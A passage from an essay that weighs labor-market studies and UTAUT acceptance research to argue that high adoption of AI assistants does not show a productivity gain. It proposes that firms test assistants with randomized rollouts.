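Gains for individual users should eventually appear in pay, hours or employment. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect, such as accounting and software development, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Users reported saving an average of about 3 percent of their working time, or roughly an hour of a 37-hour Danish work week. The researchers found no detectable change in earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

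The lack of a detectable effect on pay is limited evidence against a benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3 to 7 percent of the gains reached workers' pay. Seven percent of a 3 percent gain is about 0.2 percent, which was too small for their study to detect. The rest could have gone to employers or customers, or into work that nobody needed. The time savings are also self-reported, so they are subject to the problems METR found with self-reports, and the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

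*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found much larger effects in American payroll records. After generative AI spread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to those in less exposed occupations. Pay changed little, as in Denmark. "Exposed" means that AI could do much of the work, so the study doesn't measure whether anyone at a given firm used it. Other changes in hiring may also account for some of the fall.

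If AI does explain it, much of the harm falls on people whom acceptance surveys would not reach, such as graduates whom a firm didn't hire. The firm's remaining staff may still be happy with their AI assistant and use it daily.

### Was UTAUT ever meant to predict benefit?

In UTAUT's defense, Venkatesh and colleagues wrote in 2003 that the link from acceptance to results was still untested, and nothing in this evidence contradicts their equations. METR's developers expected AI to help and most of them kept using it, as UTAUT would predict.

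That settles the charge against the theory, but many people also treat adoption figures as evidence of benefit. One UTAUT survey statement is "Using the system increases my productivity", and a firm that finds 80 percent of its staff agreeing with it will be tempted to report a productivity gain. The developers in the 2025 trial would presumably have agreed too. Some employers even make use itself the target, as Shopify did when it added AI use to performance reviews. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, a post on the blog VibecodedThis, reports that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of how much text employees put through AI models because employees had gamed it.

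Leaderboards can't be blamed on UTAUT, but acceptance research often ends with advice to managers on how to raise acceptance. That advice is worth following only if the tool does some good. In the hypothetical firm with 100 employees, getting everyone to use an assistant that slows them down would increase the loss.

A firm can test whether an AI assistant helps before campaigning for its use. It could choose an outcome in advance, such as the days needed to close the monthly accounts and the number of later corrections, and give the assistant to a random half of its teams three months before the rest. Nobody would have to give up a tool they already had, so fewer people should refuse to take part than in METR's second experiment. If the assistant helps but some teams still avoid it, UTAUT's questionnaire is a reasonable way to start finding out why.
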